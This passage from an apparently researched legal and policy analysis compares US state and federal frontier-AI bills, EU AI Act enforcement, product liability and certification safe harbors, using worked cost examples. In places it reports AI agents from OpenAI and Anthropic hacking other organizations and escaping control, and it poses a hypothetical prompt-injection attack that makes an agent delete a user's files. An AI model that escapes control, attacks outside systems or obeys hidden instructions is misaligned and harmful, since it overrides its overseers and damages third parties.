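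Requiring more of such a firm would impose only a modest burden. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations can cost around $100m, and a firm that can afford that can afford to write a safety plan. The argument for sparing small firms is much stronger for expensive duties, such as the $150m safeguard, than for disclosure.

Other followers escape because they use less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37bn parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and the company trained it on 14.8tn tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about one-thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European Union's.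 DeepSeek's later models may have used more.

A developer can also stay below the threshold by building on somebody else's model. SB 53 counts computing power from the original training run toward a model's total, but it defines a *frontier developer* as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A follower that downloads a leader's open-weight model and cheaply removes its safeguards would therefore seem to have no duties under the law.

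One part of the definition of catastrophic risk is stricter on followers. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A follower therefore cannot excuse its model's advice on biological weapons by pointing out that a leader's model gives the same advice.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The law requires it to keep the definitions focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a follower could reach last year's dangerous level of ability without ever meeting the definition.

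### Fines and the cost of a safeguard

The follower in the worked example would buy the safeguard only if it faced a fine of at least $240m. That is 240 times California's maximum of $1m and 80 times the $3m maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A state could get closer by proving many separate violations, but California would need 240. The same problem arises when a large developer has promised a safeguard in its plan, since breaking the promise could save it far more than $1m.

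The states' fines can make a rich company publish a safety plan but are too low to make it spend much on safety. Anyone can see when a developer hasn't published a plan, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and writing a minimal plan might cost less than $1m.

A court order would be more effective than a fine against a developer that skips an expensive safety measure. New York's attorney general can ask for such an order, according to PYMNTS. California's SB 53 mentions only fines.

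### Enforcement by December 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026, so New York and Illinois could not yet enforce theirs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only official who can collect SB 53's fines. His November suit against OpenAI includes an unfair competition claim. California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

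Outsiders will have trouble judging how well developers are complying. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will describe them in aggregate and won't name developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released in June.

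The bill uses the same computing threshold as the states but divides developers into three groups. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so developers would have to report near misses such as the Hugging Face breach.

The bill would also require a developer to publish a safety plan and to hire an auditor each year if, over the previous three years, it had earned more than $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development. The plan would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let a regulator reject a plan that falls short of them. How much this would improve safety depends on regulations that nobody has written yet.

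Developers that had earned more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn over three years would face the closest scrutiny. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the government. The organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas an ordinary auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its plan. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first.

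The standard for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model can pass without a safeguard that would be worth its cost. If the leader's model in the worked example brought the public $1bn in benefits, it could pass without the $150m safeguard, because its expected harm would be only $400m. But the safeguard would prevent $300m of that harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under Judge Hand's test.

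A developer that received bad marks would have 14 days to say how it planned to address them, and the verifier would then judge whether the plan was enough. The bill does not list refusing the verifier's advice as an offense punishable by a fine, but the under secretary's regulations might require some corrections.

Verifiers would have less to lose than insurers. The bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, with an exception for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. It would not have to pay for the damage, though, and the developer would still be choosing and paying it. (The bill gives developers themselves no such protection, unlike California's SB 813, which would have rewarded certified developers with a defense against some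 lawsuits.)

### What a regulator could stop, and on what proof

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and either present or impending. It must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

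The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would expire after 45 days or, if the developer requested a hearing, a week after the hearing decision, whichever came first. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

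Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that generally favors the government.

The bill sets no probability threshold for an imminent risk. The follower's model has a 2% chance of causing $20bn of harm, which is large enough to meet the definition. A secretary might call that risk imminent as soon as the model was ready for release. The follower's lawyers would reply that a 98% chance of no accident is not an emergency. If the lawyers won, the power would cover only the most obvious threats and would not reach many skipped safeguards.

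An emergency order would work better against a judgment-proof firm than any of the bill's other remedies, because it could stop a release whether or not the firm had money. Violations would bring fines of up to $10m a day. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty managers would face even if their company could not pay the fines. Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

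But the secretary would know least about the followers, because they would not have to hire a verifier. A verifier that found an imminent danger at a very large company would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. At a smaller company, the secretary might have to rely on the developer's own report. An order would also come too late for a follower that had already published its model's weights, because anyone could have made copies.

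The bill's ordinary fines are higher than the states' because they accumulate: a developer could owe $1m for each day a violation continued. If federal rules required the $150m safeguard and the follower had a 50% chance of being caught, a 240-day violation would bring the maximum fine to $240m. The bill would also let the attorney general seek a court order, which could end the violation sooner.

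### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft legislation. Baker Botts reports that it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and give outside evaluators access. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June 2026, in which the company argued that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

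Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's approach gives developers more protection from a mistaken or politically motivated official, but if a dangerous release were imminent, a slow ruling could delay the government by days.

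Anthropic's framework would cover firms that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. The table applies the different thresholds to three invented developers, assuming that each has trained a model large enough to qualify and has had steady finances for three years.

| Developer's yearly figures | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
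|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $200m, spends $600m on AI | Basic reports only | Safety plan and audit | Exempt |
| Earns nothing, spends $1.2bn on AI | Basic reports only | Basic reports only | Covered |
| Earns $20bn, spends $20bn on AI | Full duties | Safety plan, audit and outside verifier | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act best covers the first developer, an ordinary follower with modest sales. It does not cover the second, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. Anthropic's framework covers that laboratory but exempts the ordinary follower. Congress could cover both by using only the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. The under secretary could not make that change later, because the bill allows regulations to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

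### Which state laws would give way

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. This provision has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the provision's targets.

The federal preemption would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to have federal duties. If California decided that smaller followers had become dangerous, as SB 53's findings anticipate, it could not require them to publish safety plans, so the federal law would leave those followers with fewer duties than the states might have given them.

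States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. States could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. A state law that made developers strictly liable for accidents would probably survive too, because it would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

The earlier Great American AI Act went further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models, which would also have affected California's rules on disclosing training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but judged it harmful overall because of its broad ban on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a still broader measure, a ten-year moratorium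 on state AI laws, from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company said in June that Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

Neither federal proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote on a combined AI package in December. If Congress passed the bill that month, developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, but this delay would not apply to the emergency powers. If Congress does not pass the bill, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's and Illinois's laws take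 effect.

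## The European Union: AI Act duties and the new Product Liability Directive

Developers that supply the European Union face both safety mandates and liability rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive arm, has been able to fine developers that do not comply. A new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software that reaches the market on or after December 9, 2026.

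### Duties under the AI Act

The Act applies to developers that put a model on the Union market, wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Its strictest duties for model developers concern general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the law presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so a follower with few sales owes the same duties as a leader.

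The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power than the threshold. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, list the criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users in the Union. This power could cover followers that match the leaders at lower cost. DeepSeek's V3 fell below the threshold, for example, but the Commission could designate a similar model that proved as capable as the leaders'. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, apart from a model's size and number of users.

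Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the main duties. A developer must test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

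The testing duty makes one kind of free-riding harder. If leading developers publish a better test for hacking ability, a follower that keeps using an old one risks breaking the law. The duty to mitigate risks goes further than the American disclosure laws, which mainly hold developers to their own plans.

But the Act does not name specific safeguards. A voluntary code of practice supplies some detail, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Signatories write their own safety frameworks and set their own limits on acceptable risk, so a follower can still try to promise less than a leader. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

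The Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a near miss may not count. The code is stricter and calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

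### Fines and the power to withdraw a model

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15m, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. If we treat euros as dollars for simplicity, the maximum fine reaches the $240m needed in the worked example only for a developer with yearly revenue of at least $8bn. A follower with revenue below $500m could be fined at most $15m. Even if the Commission caught every omission, the $150m safeguard would save that follower only $45m ($15m in fines and $30m in damages). A leader with revenue of $20bn could be fined up to $600m.

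The Commission's power over the model itself may matter more. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's safety documents. If those are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and ask for the source code.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can next request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw a model need only be necessary and appropriate. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would require the American secretary of commerce to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

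A developer that refuses the request can be fined up to the same maximum. If the follower expected to earn $200m from its model, it might prefer to pay $15m and keep selling, though the Commission could presumably fine it again.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. According to Mondaq, the Commission used one set of requests to ask companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that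 Chinese companies also received requests, so the Commission is already trying to apply the Act to developers abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organizations before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that the Commission received their replies on November 24.

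Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not fined either company.

The two companies may argue that the Act does not apply to a model in testing, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the Union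 market.

That answer stretches the idea of putting a model on the market, because OpenAI never chose to supply the internal model to anyone. The Commission could make a better argument from the duty to assess risks from a model's development, by saying that a developer who planned its hacking tests badly had failed to assess those risks. That argument would be easiest to make for the other model in the July test, which OpenAI had already released.

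Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough. She also thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should keep it off the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Developers may respond to that second view by saying less about what their tests find.

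American developers can also seek help from their own government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably add to that dispute.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act. It would have kept carelessness as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. A court could have ordered the developer or user of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had failed to take the care the law required.

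Once a victim had shown that a developer was careless, the proposal would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that the carelessness led to what the AI system did. Its definition of the duty of care, which Kierans and colleagues quote, included standards of conduct set by Union law. A victim could therefore have used a developer's breach of the AI Act against it in a negligence suit.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German politician who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, suspected that industry lobbying had caused the decision. Victims who want to prove carelessness have to rely on each member state's ordinary rules.

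### How the new Product Liability Directive works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly counts software as a product, while American courts have yet to settle whether it is one.

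The recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the rules) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) count AI systems as products, even those that customers use through the cloud. They exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer might therefore argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information and not a product, much as Judge Conway in *Garcia* distinguished the app from the ideas in its conversations.

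The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible claim, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that the defect or the causal link was likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

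The AI Act makes the disclosure rule more useful because it requires developers to run and record tests, and a victim can later demand those records as evidence. A small follower whose model is not subject to the systemic-risk duties may have no such records.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The recitals define this as the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so what the developer itself knew does not matter. Once a leader has published research on a danger, a follower cannot excuse itself by saying it never read the paper. A follower that still controls its model after release, for example through the ability to update it, also has to keep up with dangers that others discover later. Member states may restrict this defense.

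National law cannot cap a manufacturer's liability under the directive, so Europe could not give AI developers a limit like the one in the Price-Anderson Act for these claims. But the directive does not require insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims from a special fund.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for free would normally be exempt, but a follower that publishes its weights to attract customers to a paid service probably would not be, because the recitals treat free products with a business purpose as commercial.

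A company that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. The directive could therefore apply to a follower that removes the safeguards from a leader's open-weight model and sells the result, while California's SB 53 seems to impose no duties on that follower.

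The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9. The old directive still governs earlier products, but a developer that substantially modifies an older model through an update is legally putting a new product on the market.

Member states had until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many met the deadline. In a country that is late, a victim generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, or sue the government for the delay.

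### A consumer harmed by a foreign follower's agent

Suppose France has put the directive into its law, and in January 2027 a follower outside the Union releases an AI agent that browses the web and organizes people's files. The leaders' agents have a filter that blocks malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but the follower leaves it out. A retired teacher in Lyon subscribes through a French software company that brought the agent to the Union market. The agent reads a page with hidden instructions and deletes her family photographs, which cost €3,000 to recover.

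The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data that the victim does not use for work. The teacher can therefore claim the €3,000. She could sue the follower in France, but she might have trouble collecting abroad. Suing the French company, which is the *importer*, would be easier. Both are liable for the whole amount, and an importer that pays can try to recover the money from the follower.

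If the teacher had subscribed on the follower's own website, there might be no importer. The AI Act generally requires foreign model developers to appoint an *authorized representative* in the Union, and the directive makes a manufacturer's representative liable too. The teacher could probably sue that representative, though it might argue that its appointment under the AI Act covered the model and not the agent she bought. In some cases, an online store that sold the agent could also be liable if it failed to name a responsible company in the Union within a month.

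These rules give importers and representatives a reason to ask whether the follower has the filter, or enough insurance, before they do business with it. They have little effect if the importer is as poor as the follower.

The teacher can argue that the agent was defective by citing the leaders' filters as evidence of the safety people now expect. The follower will answer, correctly, that under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. But the follower cannot reduce its liability by blaming whoever hid the instructions in the web page or by citing a disclaimer in its contract.

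A breach of the AI Act might help her, if the follower's model has systemic risk and the follower never tested it for this kind of attack. She would argue that the follower broke a mandatory safety rule, so the court should presume a defect. The follower would reply that the rules on systemic risk are meant to protect society from large-scale harm, not one family's photographs. The directive is too new for any court to have settled the point. Even if she lost this argument, the court would have to consider relevant safety rules and any action by the Commission when deciding whether the agent was defective.

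The Commission could have acted before the teacher lost anything. If the model had passed the computing threshold, the AI Office could have asked for the follower's test results and, if they were inadequate, tried the attack itself. The Commission could then have requested the filter or the model's withdrawal. But it would first have had to pick out this follower from many developers and have a reason to see the weakness as a systemic risk, such as the agent having millions of users.

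### When the victim is a company

If the customer were instead a small wholesaler, and the hidden instructions made the agent send €50,000 to a fraudster, the wholesaler would have no claim under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The teacher would probably have no claim either if the agent had emptied her savings account, because that loss would also be purely financial.

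The wholesaler could sue for breach of contract, but software contracts often limit the seller's liability. The directive forbids such limits only for claims under its own rules.

A shop that lost three days of sales because the wholesaler could not pay its suppliers would have no contract with the follower, so it would have to rely on its own country's negligence law. French law can allow compensation for a purely financial loss if the defendant was at fault. German law generally allows it only if the defendant meant to do harm or broke a law intended to protect people like the claimant.

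The AI Liability Directive would have only partly closed this gap. It would have allowed claims by companies and might have helped the shop prove causation, but a German court would still have applied national limits on claims for financial loss. Its disclosure rule would have helped only if the agent was a high-risk system, and an agent that sorts files may not be one.

The business whose computers the worm ruined has no claim under the directive either, even though its loss is physical. The directive also excludes property that people use only for work. A victim who qualified would face another problem, because the recitals describe foreseeable use in terms of lawful behavior, and writing a worm is a crime.

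These exclusions matter a great deal for large cyberattacks, which do much of their damage to businesses. If consumers suffered $5bn of the $20bn harm in the worked example, the $150m safeguard would reduce the leader's expected payments to them by only $75m, so the directive alone would not persuade even the leader to buy it. Consumers would have to suffer at least half of the harm for the directive to be enough. The AI Act applies regardless of who the victims are, and a possible fine of $600m would probably persuade the leader to buy the safeguard. The follower would still leave it out unless the Commission or an importer kept its model off the market.

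## Safety certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Lawmakers can also reward developers for taking precautions. Under one kind of scheme, a developer shows in advance that it meets a safety standard, and in exchange, some of the people its model later harms cannot sue it. The public gets an inspection before the model is released, and the developer can be more certain about what it could owe, but some victims go without compensation.

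### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version of this trade. A government commission would license private certifiers, and developers could choose any certifier or none. The certifier would write safety standards and audit the developer once a year. Nobody could then bring a tort claim against the certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its model.

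The business ruined by the worm would have no claim against a certified follower, though it could still sue the criminal if it could identify him. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July breach. Plaintiffs could also still bring claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

A developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it was not following the standards. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer that certifier had approved would immediately lose its protection.

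Ball also describes weaker versions. For example, full protection might apply only to incidents that cause less than $500m of property damage. Above that, the law might merely presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or give it no protection.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it. He writes that his views are his own.

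### Three bills

| Bill | What the developer must do | Claims barred | What loses the protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version (California) | Have its model certified by a private body | Injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct, or loss of the certificate | Amended |
| SB 813, as enacted | Nothing, because certification is voluntary | None | Not applicable | Signed September 2026 |
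| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Publish a safety plan, follow it before release, and publish a report at release | Certain disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage | Intent or recklessness | Stalled in May 2026 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish technical documents and known limitations, and keep them up to date | Errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or harm caused by a late update | No action after June 2025 |

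The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given a certified model's developer a complete defense unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. It would also have protected businesses that used the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

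After the committee objected, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could have overcome with contrary evidence. This greatly weakened the proposed protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway.

SB 813, as Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, contains neither the defense nor the presumption, so it gives developers no safe harbor. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists that clause among the July 2026 amendments. Courts generally already treat compliance with a safety standard in much the same way. The law directs a state agency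 to set criteria for designating expert AI auditors by January 1, 2028, but no developer has to hire one. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer would write its own safety plan and summarize its own test results, without a certifier. The plan would have to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer that already had a similar plan could also qualify for protection from lawsuits by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models.

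The bill covered only disasters involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. The size threshold created an odd incentive, because a developer could owe the full amount if a model acting on its own did $900m of damage, but nothing if it did $1bn. Ball's weaker versions do the reverse and still allow lawsuits over the largest accidents.

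Suppose the $20bn accident in the worked example fell under SB 3444. Under strict liability, the leader would expect to pay $400m in damages if it left out the $150m safeguard. With the shield, it could omit the safeguard, publish a plan that didn't mention it, and expect to pay nothing unless a court found the omission reckless. The follower would have left the safeguard out even under strict liability, so the bill would have weakened liability mainly for firms like the leader, whose decisions liability influences most.

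*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. The state Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). That year Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which gives developers no protection from lawsuits.

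**The RISE Act.** Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) in June 2025. If a doctor relied on an AI system that misread a scan, and a patient's tumor went untreated, the patient could still sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The idea is that a licensed professional should check the system's work. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes her as saying that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". The bill would not affect the business ruined by the worm or the families suing over chatbots.

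The developer would have to publish a *model card* describing the system's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the standing instructions that shape the system's behavior. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the system to fail.

To get immunity under the RISE Act, a developer would need a model card at least as rigorous as those of its peers, so followers would have to keep up with the leaders' disclosures. The Act does not require any particular test or safeguard. Doctors and their malpractice insurers could use the disclosures to avoid unreliable systems, which would put some pressure on followers even without lawsuits.

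AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Like the other pending federal bills, the RISE Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What certification is worth to a follower

Suppose that strict liability applies, that a certifier requires the $150m safeguard, and that a certified developer owes nothing after an accident. Certification would save the leader $400m in expected damages, so it would join. But it would have bought the safeguard anyway, so the scheme would mainly shift the remaining $100m of expected harm from the leader to victims.

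The follower expects to pay only $40m in damages, so it would not spend $150m to avoid them. It would join only if certification cost less than $40m in total.

Below that price, a safe harbor can make the follower more careful. Suppose the certifier requires a different safeguard, which costs $25m and halves the chance of an accident. Under strict liability alone, the follower would not buy it, because doing so would save only $20m in expected damages. With certification, the follower would save the whole $40m, so it would buy the safeguard.

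A clear standard could also help when developers cannot predict what a court will require. In the earlier example of an uncertain negligence standard, the safeguard cost $150m but would have saved the leader only $130m, because the leader might still have lost in court. If the leader could get a certificate that ended its liability by installing the safeguard, it would save $160m, so it would buy the safeguard as long as the certifier charged less than $10m.

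Ball expects certification to attract customers too, especially companies in regulated industries. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggests that customers' trust might be enough reward without immunity. In the worked example, if certification also ended the follower's liability, the follower would need $110m of extra profit from new customers to justify the $150m safeguard. Without the shield, it would need $120m, because the safeguard would still save it $30m in damages. The shield adds only $10m to the follower's incentive, so SB 813 as enacted may attract followers nearly as well as the first version would have.

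The shield would be worth more to a follower that had to insure against the full $20bn, because its premium without the safeguard would be $400m. But if the insurer could check for the safeguard and lower the premium accordingly, the follower would buy the safeguard even without a safe harbor.

Certification can give a developer reason to stop at the minimum required. Suppose researchers publish a second safeguard after the leader is certified. It costs $40m and cuts the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.2%, which prevents $60m of expected harm. Under strict liability, the leader would buy it. A certified leader would save nothing by buying it, so it could wait until the certifier required it. It would lose its protection for leaving the safeguard out only if a court considered the omission reckless or grossly negligent.

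The Senate committee warned that the first version of SB 813 would leave certified developers with little reason to keep looking for new risks. Businesses using a certified model would even have a reason not to look, because their knowledge of a danger could help a victim show that they had caused harm intentionally.

Updated models could wait a long time for an audit. Ball's certifiers would audit each developer once a year, but he observes that developers update their models almost every week. The first version of SB 813 tried to address this by requiring certifiers to specify which updates would need a new certificate.

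### Certifiers that depend on their clients

In Ball's plan, developers choose their certifier, so a lenient one may win more business. He relies on the threat of losing protection to keep developers from choosing lenient certifiers. If two developers use the same lenient certifier and one causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the certifier's license and leave both developers exposed to lawsuits.

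This threat would work best on rich firms. In the worked example, a leader with the $150m safeguard would expect to pay $100m in damages if it lost its protection, while the follower's expected damages could never exceed $40m. Firms with less to lose in court would therefore have less reason to avoid a lenient certifier. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a license if most of the industry depended on it.

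The first version of SB 813 had weaker controls on certifiers. A certifier would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan for judging developers. Fathom told the Senate committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

The enacted law directs the state agency to consider whether an auditor is free of its client's control, and bars the auditor from charging a fee that depends on the result. But the client can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Ball suggests further rules for his certifiers, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the board. These rules would make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

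Leading developers might also influence the standards. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but they may prefer tests that their own employers already run. An expensive standard could hurt a follower if large customers or insurers insisted on a certificate, even though certification is voluntary and the follower could legally sell without one.

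Ball is more worried about capture by industries that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors or teachers could press a single AI regulator to restrict products that compete with them. With several certifiers, a group that won over one of them would gain less. The group might lobby the licensing commission instead, so Ball would not give the commission broad rulemaking powers.

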